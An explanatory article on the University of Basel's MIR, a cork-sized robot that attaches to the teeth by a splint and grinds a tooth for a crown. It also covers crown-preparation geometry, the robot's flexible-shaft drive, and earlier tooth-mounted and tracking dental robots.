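# MIR, the University of Basel's miniature robot for preparing teeth for crowns

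## What was announced, and what preparing a tooth for a crown involves

The Miniature Intraoral Robot, or MIR, is a prototype dental robot about the size of a wine cork that works inside the mouth. It is designed to sit on the patient's teeth and grind one of them to a digital plan, so that the tooth can take a crown, a cap that covers a damaged tooth and restores its shape. The University of Basel announced MIR on 23 June 2026, and its engineers, with colleagues in Zurich and Bern, describe it in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Robotics and Bionics*. MIR has not yet worked on a patient. So far it has ground only synthetic resin tooth models and a ceramic about as hard as tooth enamel, in the laboratory.

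Jacobs (2026) presented the robot on the university's behalf in *A mini robot to simplify dental treatment*. Swissinfo's *Swiss mini-robot set to prepare teeth for crowns* (2026) appeared the same day. The technology press picked up the story in July, with articles such as HotHardware's *Mini Robot Dentist Fits Inside Your Mouth To Precision Drill For Crowns*, and the robotics site Robohub reprinted Jacobs's article on 24 July. The term "robot dentist" overstates what MIR does, since it performs only the grinding, one part of a dentist's job. The scientific paper has a narrower title, *Miniature Intraoral Robot (MIR) for Minimally Invasive Tooth Preparation*.

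According to Dental Tribune, a news outlet for the profession, the idea came from Ronald Jung, a dentist who directs the Clinic of Reconstructive Dentistry at the University of Zurich. His clinic supplied the dental expertise and measured how far patients can open their mouths, which set the limit on the robot's size. The engineering was centred in Basel, at Georg Rauter's BIROMED-Lab (Bio-Inspired RObots for MEDicine). Yukiko Tomooka of that laboratory is the first of the paper's ten authors. The third partner was Manuela Eugster, who heads the Neuro Robotics Group at the University of Bern. She and Rauter had worked together on an earlier miniature surgical robot that, like MIR, was driven by motors outside the patient. A University of Basel fact sheet (2023) lists dentistry among the uses then being studied for that mechanism, along with cutting bone with a laser and replacing knee cartilage.

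The project received funding through Innosuisse, the Swiss government's innovation agency. The University of Basel's *Innosuisse Grant for Prof. Georg Rauter* lists an overall budget of more than two million Swiss francs and a planned start in May 2023. It names Rauter, Jung and Christian Rähle as the project's leaders. Rähle was chief technology officer of Camlog Biotechnologies, the Basel dental company that took part as industrial partner.

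In *Innovative Mini Robot for Dentistry*, the University of Zurich's own account, Nyfeler quotes Jung as wanting to change how dentists restore a tooth with "a crown, onlay, inlay or veneer". An inlay fits into a cavity in the chewing surface, an onlay also covers one or more of the tooth's cusps, and a veneer is a thin facing on the front. The announcement's main example is a crown, which requires grinding all the way round the tooth.

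### Why a tooth gets a crown

Enamel, the hardest tissue in the body, covers the visible part of a tooth. It has no nerves and cannot grow back. The dentine beneath it is softer and makes up most of the tooth. Microscopic channels run through the dentine to the pulp, the soft core that holds the nerve and blood vessels. Decay spreads more easily once it breaks through the enamel into the dentine. If it reaches the pulp, the tooth may need a root canal treatment, in which the dentist cleans out the core and seals it.

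A dentist repairs a small cavity with a filling, but a filling needs sound tooth around it for support, and a large cavity may leave too little. The first reason for a crown listed by HealthLink BC, British Columbia's health information service, is a tooth too broken or decayed for a filling to fix. It also lists defective old fillings and appearance. The crown replaces the tooth's whole visible surface down to about the gum line and can be metal, ceramic, or porcelain fused to metal.

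A crown made of any of these materials must be thick enough to survive chewing. If it were placed over a full-sized tooth, it would stand too high against the opposing teeth and bulge at the sides, so the dentist first makes the tooth smaller with a bur, the rotating cutting tip of a dental drill. This step, called tooth preparation, permanently removes healthy tissue along with decayed tissue.

### The shape a crown needs

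A prepared molar looks roughly like a short cone with its point cut off, standing on a narrow ledge. The dentist lowers the top, slopes the sides slightly inwards, and finishes the cut with a clean edge all the way round.

How deep to cut depends mainly on the crown's material. *Designing tooth preparations for optimal success* (2004), a review of the guidelines, gives figures for metal crowns. Seidel, Johannes and colleagues (2025) collected the manufacturers' requirements for modern ceramics in *Quantitative analysis of substance removal during tooth preparation for full ceramic restorations*. The two common ceramics are lithium disilicate and zirconia, and zirconia is the stronger.

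| Type of crown | Depth from above | Depth at the sides or margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metal | at least 1.0 mm | at least 0.5 mm on the walls, 0.3 mm at the edge | *Designing tooth preparations for optimal success* |
| Zirconia, thinnest guideline | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm | Seidel and colleagues |
| Lithium disilicate, bonded with adhesive resin | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm | Seidel and colleagues |
| Lithium disilicate, conventional cement | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm | Seidel and colleagues |

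The pulp limits the maximum depth of the cut. According to the 2004 review, the dentist cannot take more than 1 mm off the side facing the lips or cheek on many teeth, because the tissue over the pulp is too thin there. On the biting surface, 2 mm is possible even on young teeth. The intended cut is therefore only a millimetre or two deep, and a few tenths of a millimetre are a good share of it.

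Taper is the inward lean of the walls, measured as the angle between one wall and the vertical. Some taper is necessary because a crown is rigid and has to slide down over the tooth, and a wall that leans outwards even slightly (an undercut) would block it. With too much taper, the crown comes off easily. Dental papers usually give the total convergence angle, which is the angle between two opposite walls and is twice the taper if both walls lean equally.

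*Tooth preparations for complete crowns* (Goodacre, Campagni and Aquilino, 2001) reviewed 250 years of practice and recommended a convergence of 10 to 20 degrees, which is a taper of 5 to 10 degrees. It also recommended walls at least 4 mm high on molars and 3 mm on other teeth, because a short stump holds a crown badly whatever its angle. If a tooth doesn't meet these recommendations, the dentist can cut grooves or boxes into the walls to give the crown more to grip.

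The recommended convergence angle rose from 5 degrees in a 1955 study to 16 degrees in later work, according to *Convergence angles of all-ceramic full crown preparations performed in Dubai private practice* (Abdulla, Khamis and colleagues, 2018). The reason for choosing 16 was that crowns at 22 degrees resisted dislodging forces too poorly, while reducing the angle to 10 degrees did not significantly improve retention.

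Dentists rarely achieve these figures. Abdulla and colleagues scanned casts of 206 preparations by 154 dentists in Dubai and found an average taper of 14.3 degrees. It was a convenience sample, and some dentists declined to take part, so it does not represent Dubai as a whole. But Seidel and colleagues cite studies from elsewhere with similar average tapers, of roughly 11 to 16 degrees. On a wall 4 mm high, a taper of 8 degrees, which corresponds to a 16-degree convergence, brings the top edge in by 0.56 mm. A taper of 14.3 degrees brings it in by 1.02 mm, so with the same finish line the wall loses nearly half a millimetre more at the top.

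Abdulla and colleagues point to the difficulty of angling a drill at the back of the mouth, the tongue, and the natural bulge of molars as reasons for wide tapers. They also note that one group of students produced angles much like those of experienced dentists, so lack of skill is probably not the main reason. A crown can stay on despite a wide taper, because adhesive resins bond ceramic crowns to the tooth and make them less dependent on near-parallel walls. The researchers worry more about the pulp, which ends up with less tissue over it.

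The finish line is the edge of the prepared surface, at the bottom of the walls, where the crown's margin must meet the tooth. Cement fills any gap there, and bacteria can collect if the fit is poor. The two usual forms are the chamfer, a shallow curved edge, and the shoulder, a squarer ledge that leaves more room for ceramic but requires removing more tooth. Goodacre and colleagues found no good evidence that one form gives a closer fit than another. They preferred a finish line above the gum where the tooth's condition and appearance allow it.

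Of everything that Seidel and colleagues varied, the distance between the finish line and the enamel's lower border had the largest effect on how much of the tooth was removed. A full crown almost by definition brings the finish line close to that border. In their model, preparing a molar for even the thinnest zirconia full crown removed 43% of the visible part of the tooth.

### The usual course of treatment

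Conventional treatment typically takes two visits after the dentist has found the problem. At the first visit, the dentist numbs the tooth and the gum around it, then removes the decay and any failing filling. If too little tooth remains to support a crown, the dentist builds up the core with filling material. The grinding described above begins after these steps.

Next the dentist records the shape of the prepared tooth. Traditionally this is done with an impression, in which the patient bites into a tray of soft material, or the dentist presses it onto the teeth, and the material sets into a mould of the prepared tooth and its neighbours. *Dental Crowns*, a patient guide from the University of Bristol's dental school, also describes a mould taken before the grinding, which the laboratory can use to reproduce the natural bite. Many practices now scan the teeth instead. *Dental crowns*, from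 the US government's health information service MedlinePlus, adds that the impression sometimes has to wait for a second visit, so a crown does not always take two visits.

Before the patient goes home, the dentist has to cover the tooth with a temporary crown, attached with a weak cement so that it can be removed later. Grinding has opened the channels in the dentine, which makes the tooth sensitive and gives bacteria a path to the pulp. If the tooth is left bare, the gum can also grow into the new space, and the neighbouring teeth can drift. A dental laboratory then makes the final crown, which takes about two weeks according to Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *What is a crown?*.

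At the second visit the dentist takes off the temporary crown, cleans the tooth and tries on the final one. They check the edge, the bite and the colour, adjust it where necessary, and cement it in place. If the crown fits badly, it may have to go back to the laboratory.

The laboratory makes the crown from a record of the tooth as the dentist left it, so the dentist does not have to reproduce a surface specified in advance. If the dentist cuts a wall at 14 degrees instead of 8, the laboratory makes the inside of the crown to match. The prepared tooth still needs an acceptable shape, with no undercuts and a readable finish line.

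### Scans and machine-made crowns

An intraoral scan is a three-dimensional digital image of the teeth. The dentist moves a wand with a camera in its tip over the teeth, and software joins the overlapping pictures into one surface. That surface can go straight into computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM), in which a dentist or technician designs the crown on a screen and a milling machine cuts it from a block of ceramic. The machine cuts zirconia crowns oversized, while the material is still soft, because they shrink by about a fifth when a furnace hardens them.

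Some practices have their own scanner and milling machine, so they can grind the tooth, scan it, and mill and fit a ceramic crown in a single visit. The Oral Health Foundation, a British charity, tells patients about this option but warns that it often costs more. Even in these practices, the crown is made only after the tooth has been ground and scanned.

Software can also design the preparation. For their study, which was not designed with a robot in mind, Seidel and colleagues scanned a plastic upper molar and had a program subtract one shape after another from the digital tooth, varying the taper, the depth of the chamfer, the height of the finish line and the amount removed from the top. This gave them 720 different preparations of the same molar, each with its volume loss calculated.

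MIR's developers want to cut such a design into a real tooth. Once the planned surface exists as a file, a machine can make the crown while the tooth is still whole. The University of Basel's *Miniature Intraoral Robot (MIR) Performing Minimal-invasive Personalized Precision Dentistry* gives the project's aim as grinding the tooth and then immediately inserting a crown made beforehand. This could save the patient an appointment. In the conventional order, the crown is made to fit the tooth as the dentist actually cut it. A prefabricated crown doesn't allow for deviations from the plan in the same way, because its inner surface and margin are final before grinding starts.

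## How the robot fits and moves inside the mouth

To grind a molar, MIR has to fit between that tooth and the teeth opposite. The lower jaw swings on joints just in front of the ears, so the gap between the upper and lower teeth narrows toward the back of the mouth. Most published measurements come from the front. Yu (2019), in *Measurement of maximum vertical space between teeth*, reviewed studies from a dozen countries that found average openings of about 42 to 55 mm between the upper and lower incisors.

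The opening is much smaller further back in the mouth. In *A Patient-Specific Digital Twin Model for Haptic-Based Dental Simulation*, Constantin, Pantea and colleagues (2026) held a patient's mouth open for scanning and measured a gap of about 55 mm at her incisors and about 30 mm at her first molars. *Assessment of Occlusal Vertical Dimension Change in Mechanical and Virtual Articulation* gives a ratio of 1 to 1.575 between the molar gap and the incisor gap, though only for openings of a few millimetres.

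Jung's clinic in Zurich measured 100 patients at the molars because it had found too little existing data on that region. In Dental Tribune's *Miniature intra-oral robot could transform restorative dentistry workflows*, Jung gives the low end as 16 to 17 mm.

Existing dental equipment is also limited by how wide patients can open their mouths. Yu measured this in 150 adults to see whether a guided implant drill would fit. The drill and its plastic guide need about 45 mm, and only 76% of the women had that much room even at the front teeth. Yu concluded that the drill could not be used at the first premolar or the second molar.

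MIR is smaller than that, at 43 mm long, 26.4 mm wide and 27.6 mm tall, according to HotHardware. It is too tall for a gap of 16 or 17 mm and is a tight fit even in an ordinary mouth. The measurements above suggest that the incisor gap is about 1.6 to 1.8 times the first-molar gap, so making 27.6 mm of room at the first molar means opening 43 to 51 mm at the front, which is about as wide as many adults can go. For patients under sedation or a general anaesthetic, work on back teeth typically needs an opening of about 40 mm, according to *An integrated approach to tracking mandibular position*.

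Neither Jung nor Jacobs explains how a robot 27.6 mm tall would fit in a 16 mm gap. It seems most likely that the current prototype is too tall for the back teeth of some patients. Part of the frame could sit beside the tooth, towards the gum, because the bur has to reach down the tooth's sides. But a molar shows only about 7 or 8 mm above the gum, and the robot is more than 10 mm too tall. The tallest part could also lie further forward, where the gap between the jaws is wider. The University of Basel's photographs show the robot in the mouth of a plastic model, so they don't show whether it would fit in a patient's.

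It is hard to estimate how many patients this would exclude. By the same conversion, an opening of 16 to 17 mm at the first molar corresponds to only 25 to 31 mm at the incisors, well below the averages that Yu collected. If Jung meant teeth behind the first molar, where the gap is even narrower, such patients may be more common.

### Motors outside the mouth

Jung says the motors are outside the mouth because there is too little space inside it. Rauter and Eugster's earlier surgical robot, for example, used electric motors 25 mm in diameter. Each of those is nearly as wide as MIR is tall, and a robot that moves in several directions needs several of them.

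MIR's motors drive it through flexible shafts, which work much like the cable of an old mechanical speedometer. Turning one end turns the other, even round a bend. Eugster, Merlet and colleagues (2021) describe the earlier robot's shafts in *Miniature parallel robot with submillimeter positioning accuracy for minimally invasive laser osteotomy*. Each was 325 mm long and 1.4 mm thick, made of 0.2 mm steel wire coiled alternately to the left and to the right. The opposed windings resist twisting in both directions but let the shaft bend down to a radius of about 20 mm.

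Removing the motors from the part inside the patient makes that part smaller, lighter and simpler, and keeps the motors' electric current out of the body. It also reduces control over the far end of the shaft. Friction wastes some of the motor's energy. The shaft twists slightly under load, so its far end lags behind the motor. Any looseness in the parts it drives (backlash) lets the motor turn a little before they move.

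Eugster and colleagues kept these losses small with a leadscrew, a fine threaded rod at the far end of each shaft. As the shaft turns the screw, a nut travels along it. The screw's pitch, the distance the nut moves in one full turn, was 0.25 mm. The nut's true position is then

pitch × (motor angle + twist error) ÷ 360° + play.

Eugster and colleagues allowed for up to 20 degrees of twist in the shaft. Because the screw moves the nut 0.25 mm per full turn, that twist shifts the nut by only 0.014 mm. If the shaft had swung a 10 mm lever directly, the same twist would have moved the lever's end by about 3.5 mm. The play between screw and nut added roughly 0.01 mm. With the limited resolution of the encoders, the sensors that measure how far each motor has turned, the estimated uncertainty in the nut's position came to 0.02 mm.

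This arrangement let the engineers leave sensors out of the robot. They had found no commercial sensor that was both small enough to fit inside and precise enough to be useful, so they calculated each nut's position from the motor outside. MIR uses the same method. Its encoders are about 30 cm from the robot, according to HotHardware.

Other designs use cables, called tendons, to move the robot. The Basel group's first model of the surgical robot, a scaled-up version 115 mm long, had tendons running through tubes and over pulleys. Eugster and colleagues abandoned them because tendons rub, wear and stretch, and these problems do not lessen as the robot gets smaller. The pulleys could not be made much smaller either, because a tendon can bend only so tightly. Tendons can still work in a larger dental robot. *A Compact Dental Robotic System Using Soft Bracing Technique* proposed one with tendons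 in sheaths, to make its manipulator lighter and more compact than an industrial arm.

ADA News, the American Dental Association's news service, summarises the MIR paper's results in *Is mini robot the future of crown placement preparation?* The researchers reported that the shafts passed on torque, or turning force, one-to-one and without delay at various speeds. This is encouraging, because a shaft that twisted too much would show a lag. However, the article gives no figures for the load, and shafts twist more under heavier loads.

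Cables and tubes run to the robot, as well as the shafts. The tubes may well supply the bur, because conventional dental handpieces (the part of a drill that the dentist holds) commonly use compressed air to spin the bur and water to cool it. In 2023, the Basel laboratory offered a master's student the separate problem of spinning the bur, rather than moving it. The University of Basel's *Miniature milling mechanism for an intraoral robot* called for a mechanism that would turn the bur at 200,000 to 450,000 revolutions per minute and still fit inside the robot. The main difficulty was getting enough torque from such a small mechanism. Jung now speaks of assembling the bur with "the dental handpiece", so the prototype appears to use at least part of a conventional one.

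### The laser robot behind the design

The surgical robot with the 1.4 mm shafts was designed to cut bone with a laser. Replacing part of a worn knee joint requires long, accurate cuts in bone, and saws and mills need both force and room to make them. A laser needs hardly any force, but it has to return to the same line many times in steps of less than a millimetre, which is too precise for a human hand. *Robotic Endoscope System for Future Application in Minimally Invasive Laser Osteotomy* explains that the robotic laser cutters available at the time worked from a large arm with a direct line of sight to the bone, so the surgeon had to expose the whole bone first. Eugster and colleagues wanted to put the laser on the tip of an endoscope, a slender instrument inserted through a small opening. They limited themselves to a height of less than 8 mm.

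MIR uses a parallel mechanism, in which several linkages side by side connect the base to one moving platform that carries the tool. Flight simulators stand on the same kind of mechanism. In an ordinary, serial robot arm, each joint is mounted on the one before, so an error near the base affects everything beyond it, including the tool at the end. Parallel mechanisms tend to be stiff for their size, but they don't reach far.

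In the laser robot the bone serves as the base. Two thin legs stand on it 11.5 mm apart, and the robot's body, 17 mm long and 7.5 mm wide, sits between them. Each side of the body has two leadscrews with a nut on each. Two arms, each 3 mm long, join the pair of nuts to the leg on that side, like a pair of compasses with the hinge at the leg. The four screws produce three movements:

- If all four nuts move 1 mm along their screws in the same direction, the body slides 1 mm lengthwise.
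- If the two nuts on one side spread apart, the compasses flatten and draw the body towards that leg.
- If the nuts on one side move further along than those on the other, the body turns.

Pythagoras' theorem gives the sideways movement. If the nuts on one side are *s* millimetres apart, the gap between the leg and the line of the screws is √(3² − (*s*/2)²) mm. With the nuts 4 mm apart, the gap is 2.2 mm. As long as the body points straight ahead, the gaps on its two sides add up to 3.7 mm, so the other gap is 1.5 mm and the other pair of nuts is 5.2 mm apart.

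The robot has four motors for three movements, so the screws cannot move independently. If one nut lags behind the others, it puts the mechanism under strain. During the tests, the controller let the robot advance only while every nut was within 0.1 mm of its intended position.

Eugster and colleagues kept the two nuts on each side 0.5 to 2.5 mm apart to avoid two positions that engineers call singularities. When the nuts meet, the compasses are fully closed, and spreading the nuts a little barely moves the body sideways. When the nuts are almost 6 mm apart, the arms lie nearly flat, and a tiny error in the nuts' positions shifts the body a long way.

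The researchers tested the robot's accuracy by sending it round a set path ten times, in alternating directions. It stopped for two seconds at each of 33 checkpoints while six cameras recorded its position from reflective markers. The average positioning error was 0.069 mm and the largest was 0.176 mm. The target was 0.25 mm, half the planned width of the laser spot, so that neighbouring spots would join into a continuous cut.

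These are good results for a machine with no internal sensors, but the test conditions helped. The engineers reset the measured position to zero before each run, so the figures leave out any drift between runs. The robot also moved slowly, at no more than 1.6 mm a minute between checkpoints. The calculated uncertainty of the screws accounted for only about 0.04 mm of error at the laser. The researchers had expected looseness in the joints and manufacturing inaccuracies to add more.

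Eugster and colleagues call their control system closed-loop. The controller compared each motor's angle with its target angle and corrected the difference, but it did not use the camera measurements to correct the laser's position. ADA News uses the term "open-loop control" for MIR, since nothing in the prototype measures where the bur has gone.

### What had to change for teeth

The laboratory considered other tools for the mechanism early on. The University of Basel's fact sheet *Miniature Robot with Submillimetre Accuracy for Surgical Tool Positioning* mentions dentistry and also lists milling, drilling and printing living tissue inside the body as possible applications. It includes a US patent, "Medical Endodevice" (US11617495B2), under the names Eugster, Rauter and P. Weber, and gives its date as 2017. The laboratory's advertisements for student projects on MIR describe the dental robot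 as based on technology previously developed there.

MIR kept the outside motors, the flexible shafts and the principle of attaching the robot directly to the part it works on. It also kept a parallel mechanism, according to *Miniature robot control for minimally invasive tooth preparation* (2024), another University of Basel student project. The table compares MIR with the laser robot, whose figures come from Eugster and colleagues. MIR's size comes from HotHardware, and its movements come from the 2024 project.

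| | Laser robot | MIR |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 17 × 7.5 × 7.6 mm, without the legs | 43 × 26.4 × 27.6 mm |
| Movements | two straight, one turning | three straight, one turning |
| Tool | laser | rotating bur |
| Attached to | bone, by two legs | teeth, by a splint |

MIR's extra movement is presumably up and down, because a bur has to come down onto the tooth and follow its surface. The older robot used a laser, which can cut from a fixed height, so it only needed to move parallel to the bone.

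The laser robot's mechanism also had too little reach to move a bur all the way round a molar, which is necessary for grinding the sides. It could cover an area of 34 mm², with straight runs of up to 5 mm in one direction and 7.5 mm in the other, while a molar is about 10 mm across. By outside dimensions, MIR has about thirty times the volume of the laser robot's body, and the need for more reach must account for some of the difference.

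The change from a laser to a bur matters most for accuracy. Eugster and colleagues chose a laser because mechanical bone cutting can involve forces of up to 21 newtons, which are hard for a tiny mechanism to withstand. MIR's bur reintroduces contact forces, though Jacobs reports less than 5 newtons in its tests. Any force on the bur bends the frame a little and twists the shafts. The laser robot's 0.069 mm figure was measured with nothing pushing against it, so it is weak evidence of how accurately MIR grinds.

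Some dental robots have more than MIR's four movements. *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* (2026) describes a robot that holds an ordinary dental handpiece on an industrial arm beside the patient. The arm has six independent movements, enough to place the bur anywhere within reach at any angle, and the software uses them to tilt the handpiece away from the cheek and tongue. MIR cannot tilt its bur in every direction. If its one turning movement is the same as the laser robot's, it turns the bur about the bur's own axis, which has no effect because the bur is already spinning. The slope of the prepared walls would then have to come from a tapered bur, which leaves a tapered wall when held upright.

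The student projects show the rough order of development. A project to find a way to drive the bur was due to start in November 2023. In summer 2024, the laboratory wanted a student to plan the bur's paths and program the robot to follow them. One difficulty it named was finding smooth paths that avoid singularities, as with the laser robot.

From October 2024 to January 2025, Rauter and Yukiko Tomooka ran a project on the robot's structure and vibration, listed in the university's records as *Structural and modal analysis of the novel miniature intraoral robot*. Modal analysis finds an object's natural frequencies, the ones at which it tends to vibrate. A bur turning at 200,000 to 450,000 revolutions per minute shakes whatever holds it about 3,300 to 7,500 times a second. If one of the robot's natural frequencies lies in that range, the vibration can build up and spoil the cut. Jung lists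 better mechanical stability among the aims for the next prototype.

### Grinding from above, then around the sides

MIR prepares a tooth in two steps. First, a wide bur working from above lowers the chewing surface. Then a longer, thinner bur goes round the tooth and shapes the sides.

The choice of burs depends on the space around the tooth. A wide bur clears a broad surface in few passes, but it would cut into the neighbouring teeth if it went down between them. A thin bur fits there, and it must be long to reach from the top of the tooth to the finish line near the gum. The long bur needs more space above the tooth, so it probably helps that the wide bur has already taken a millimetre or so off the top.

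Like MIR, the software in *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* separates the top from the sides on molars and premolars before it plans the bur's path. It starts from a technician's digital model of the finished tooth and locates the finish line on it before planning.

To guide the bur's cutting surface along such a path, the robot's software has to account for how far the bur sticks out from the platform and at what angle, because the mechanism's equations give only the platform's position. If a bur leans by one degree, a point 10 mm along it is off by 0.17 mm, about as much as the laser robot's largest error. Changing burs between the steps changes the length and may change the angle. Jung told Dental Tribune that the robot's movement calculations do not yet fully include the bur's exact position and orientation after assembly, and that the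 next prototype should correct this.

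## Fixing the robot to the teeth instead of following the head

Before a tooth-preparation robot grinds anything, it needs registration, the process of locating the real tooth in the robot's coordinates. Registration matches the planned surface, stored in a file, to the tooth in the patient's mouth. If the tooth then shifts relative to the robot's base, the bur cuts the planned shape in the wrong place, even if the robot's software has the bur's exact position.

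Patients under local anaesthetic still breathe, swallow and flinch. *The evolution of robotics*, a review of robots that place dental implants (artificial roots set into the jawbone), notes that these patients find it hard to keep completely still. With some of these robots, movement during the operation can mean repeating the registration. If the head nods about a point in the neck 150 mm from the tooth, one degree of movement shifts the tooth by 2.6 mm, which is more than the usual depth of the cut. The lower jaw also moves separately from the skull, so a lower molar can shift while the head stays still.

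Engineers can hold the patient still, track the patient and move the robot to match, or fix the robot to the teeth.

### Holding the patient still, or tracking the movement

Otani, Raigrodski and colleagues (2015), in *In vitro evaluation of accuracy and precision of automated robotic tooth preparation*, tested a robot on a jaw that could not move. They screwed model front teeth into a plastic jaw, fixed the jaw to a table, and had an industrial arm with a dental handpiece prepare ten of the teeth for veneers. To register the arm to each tooth by touch, they made three small dents in the front of the tooth and fitted the arm's round bur into each one. The dents were 0.45 mm deep in places where the plan removed 0.5 mm, so the grinding erased them.

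The robot's cuts deviated from the plan by 0.133 mm on average, against 0.112 mm for a clinician who prepared another ten teeth by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant. The robot did better at the finish line (0.087 mm against 0.125 mm) but much worse at the biting edge (0.350 mm against 0.195 mm). Otani and colleagues suspect that the bur pressed harder at the biting edge and pushed the model tooth out of position. They warn that this could happen in patients too, because the periodontal ligament, the thin layer of fibres that holds a real tooth in its socket, gives a little under pressure. A tooth can therefore move slightly even when the jaw is held still. It also seems unlikely that an awake patient would accept having their jaw held as firmly as one bolted to a table.

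Implant robots generally track the patient instead. *The evolution of robotics* describes one such robot, a Chinese system called Yakebot. A bracket on the patient's teeth holds visual markers outside the mouth, and the end of the robot's arm has markers too. For registration, the operator touches a probe to a series of holes in a plate on the jaw. During drilling, two cameras follow both sets of markers, and the software calculates how far the drill has strayed from its correct position relative to the jaw. It sends the arm a new command every 0.008 seconds, and the arm follows the patient's movement within 0.2 seconds.

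The delay is one source of error. If the jaw drifts at 1 mm per second and the arm runs 0.2 seconds behind, the tool is 0.2 mm out of place, and a flinch is much faster. The cameras also have their own measurement error, and blood on a marker or an object blocking it can interrupt the tracking. In one clinical trial that the review cites, the tops of implants placed by an autonomous robot were 0.43 mm from the plan on average, though that figure includes errors unrelated to tracking, such as the drill wandering towards softer bone. The review rates this as good accuracy for an implant, but it would be poor for a crown, since the thinnest zirconia crowns need a cut only 0.5 mm deep.

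Yomi, an American implant robot, tracks the jaw mechanically rather than optically. A jointed measuring arm connects to the patient's teeth, and sensors in the joints give the position of the jaw. This avoids the problem of blocked cameras, but Yomi, like Yakebot, still depends on a part attached to the teeth. If that part slips, the robot works in the wrong place.

Some robot arms for preparing teeth also use optical tracking, including those in *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* and in *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Robotic System for Full Crown Preparation* by Fang, Liu and colleagues. Jung told Dental Tribune that continuous tracking and compensation add a source of error and make high precision particularly difficult.

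### MIR's splint

More than twenty years ago, surgeons had a robot that avoided both restraint and tracking. *Bone-Mounted Miniature Robot for Surgical Procedures* (Shoham, Burman and colleagues, 2003) describes a small robot mounted on the patient's bone near the operation site, where it positioned a drill or needle. The robot and the bone formed a single rigid body, so the patient could move without disturbing the alignment. The Basel group's laser robot, which stands on the bone on two legs, works on the same principle.

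A custom-made splint that fits over the patient's teeth holds MIR in place. According to Jacobs, the splint's shape comes from the intraoral scan that the dentist takes to plan the crown, and HotHardware adds that the splint is 3D-printed. The robot moves with the jaw, so patients could move their heads fairly freely during the grinding, according to Nyfeler. This freedom is limited because flexible shafts, cables and tubes still connect the robot to equipment outside the mouth. When the head turns, they will pull on the robot, and the splint has to resist the pull.

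A splint like this can also register the robot to the teeth. Its underside matches the scanned teeth, and its designer decides where the robot's mount sits relative to them. If the splint seats fully and the robot fits its mount in only one position, the tooth's location in the robot's coordinates is known from the design, without cameras or probes.

This method's errors come from the scan, the printing and the fit of the splint. They stay roughly constant once the splint is on, whereas tracking errors vary from moment to moment. A constant error can still spoil a crown. Debris 0.1 mm thick under the splint would lift the robot, and the whole cut with it, by up to about that much.

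MIR's motor encoders could not detect such an error. Position sensors inside the robot would not detect it either if they measure the bur's position relative to the robot's base. Someone would have to check the bur's position against the tooth, perhaps with the camera the researchers plan to add.

The photographs of the plastic model show MIR on a splint, but in the grinding experiments the researchers centred the robot on each test piece by hand. The published accuracy figures therefore don't include the errors of a splint on real teeth. Jung says the next version will use a "smart bite block" to position the robot repeatably relative to the tooth. A bite block is usually a wedge that a patient bites on to keep the mouth open. Jung doesn't explain what makes this one smart, or whether it would replace the splint or form part of it.

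### Earlier robots attached to the teeth

Nyfeler contrasts MIR with existing dental robots, which are "normally mounted outside the oral cavity on large robotic arms" and either restrain or track the patient. Most do work this way, but a team from Peking University and Beihang University in Beijing attached a tooth-preparation robot to the teeth more than a decade ago.

The team's robot steered a laser. *Preliminary experiments of a miniature robotic system for tooth ablation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) presented an early version, whose design requirements included small size. A later review, *Robotics in Dentistry* (Liu, Watanabe and Ichikawa, 2023), describes a 2013 device called LaserBot as small enough to mount on any tooth, but notes that cutting took much longer than expected. In tests published in 2014, the team needed 3.5 hours to shape dentine.

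By 2016 the robot was much faster. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *An automatic tooth preparation technique*, used it to prepare 15 extracted human first molars for full metal crowns. They set each molar in a model jaw inside a phantom head, a dummy that dental students practise on, and proceeded as follows:

1. They scanned the teeth.
2. They fastened a 3D-printed fixture over the target tooth and its neighbours, with a silicone rubber seal that helped to hold it and protected the gum.
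3. They scanned everything again with the fixture in place. Software matched the surfaces common to both scans, which gave the fixture's position relative to the tooth.
4. They docked the robot rigidly to the fixture. A jointed arm carried the laser beam to the robot and could follow small movements of the patient.
5. Two fast-moving mirrors swept the beam over the tooth. After every five passes, which removed 46 micrometres (0.046 mm), a lens moved the focus down by the same amount.

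The second scan records where the fixture sits, so the cut can still be accurate if the fixture is slightly crooked. MIR's dentist could also scan the seated splint, although neither Jacobs nor Nyfeler mentions this step.

Each tooth took 17 minutes, and the average error in its shape was between 0.05 and 0.17 mm. The laser cut the chewing surface 2.097 mm deep on average instead of the planned 2 mm, and the angle between opposite walls was 7 degrees instead of 6. Every measured depth was greater than 2 mm, so a consistent bias caused much of the depth error, and recalibration might reduce it. The phantom head could imitate a patient's movements, but Yuan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for cutting while it moved, so their study doesn't show how well fixing the robot to the teeth preserves accuracy when a patient moves.

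*A preliminary study on a tooth preparation robot* (Yuan and Lyu, 2019) reports 15 molars with the same angle error, average depth and range of shape errors. These are almost certainly the same teeth, so the later paper shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### Why the laser did not reach patients

A laser suits a robot attached to the teeth because the beam doesn't push on the tooth, so the fixture carries little more than the robot's weight. It also produces less noise and vibration than a drill. The main danger is heat. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Regulation and Measurement of the Heat Generated by Automatic Tooth Preparation*, placed temperature sensors inside the pulp chambers of ten extracted molars while a robot prepared them with a laser. The average temperature in the chambers was 52 °C without cooling and 32 °C with a stream of air.

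Yuan, Zheng and colleagues concluded that air cooling kept the pulp below the threshold for damage, but even the cooled chamber was about 8 °C warmer than their 24 °C laboratory. They cite a classic finding that a rise of more than 5.6 °C can damage the pulp. A living tooth would also start warmer, near body temperature. The researchers themselves wanted the experiment repeated in conditions that simulate the mouth.

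Heat can also crack the enamel and discolour the tooth by charring it. The team chose lasers with pulses lasting picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less, because such short pulses remove material before much heat can spread. These lasers were large and expensive, and their settings had to change with the hardness of the tooth. Teeth that need crowns also often contain old fillings, which complicate the cutting.

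The limited choice of shapes may have been just as serious. The robot could prepare teeth only for full crowns without a shoulder at the finish line. That suits metal crowns, but ceramic ones generally need a thicker margin. Cutting the waste away in larger pieces instead of vaporising it layer by layer could have saved time, but the tooth then blocked the beam from reaching the bottom of the cut.

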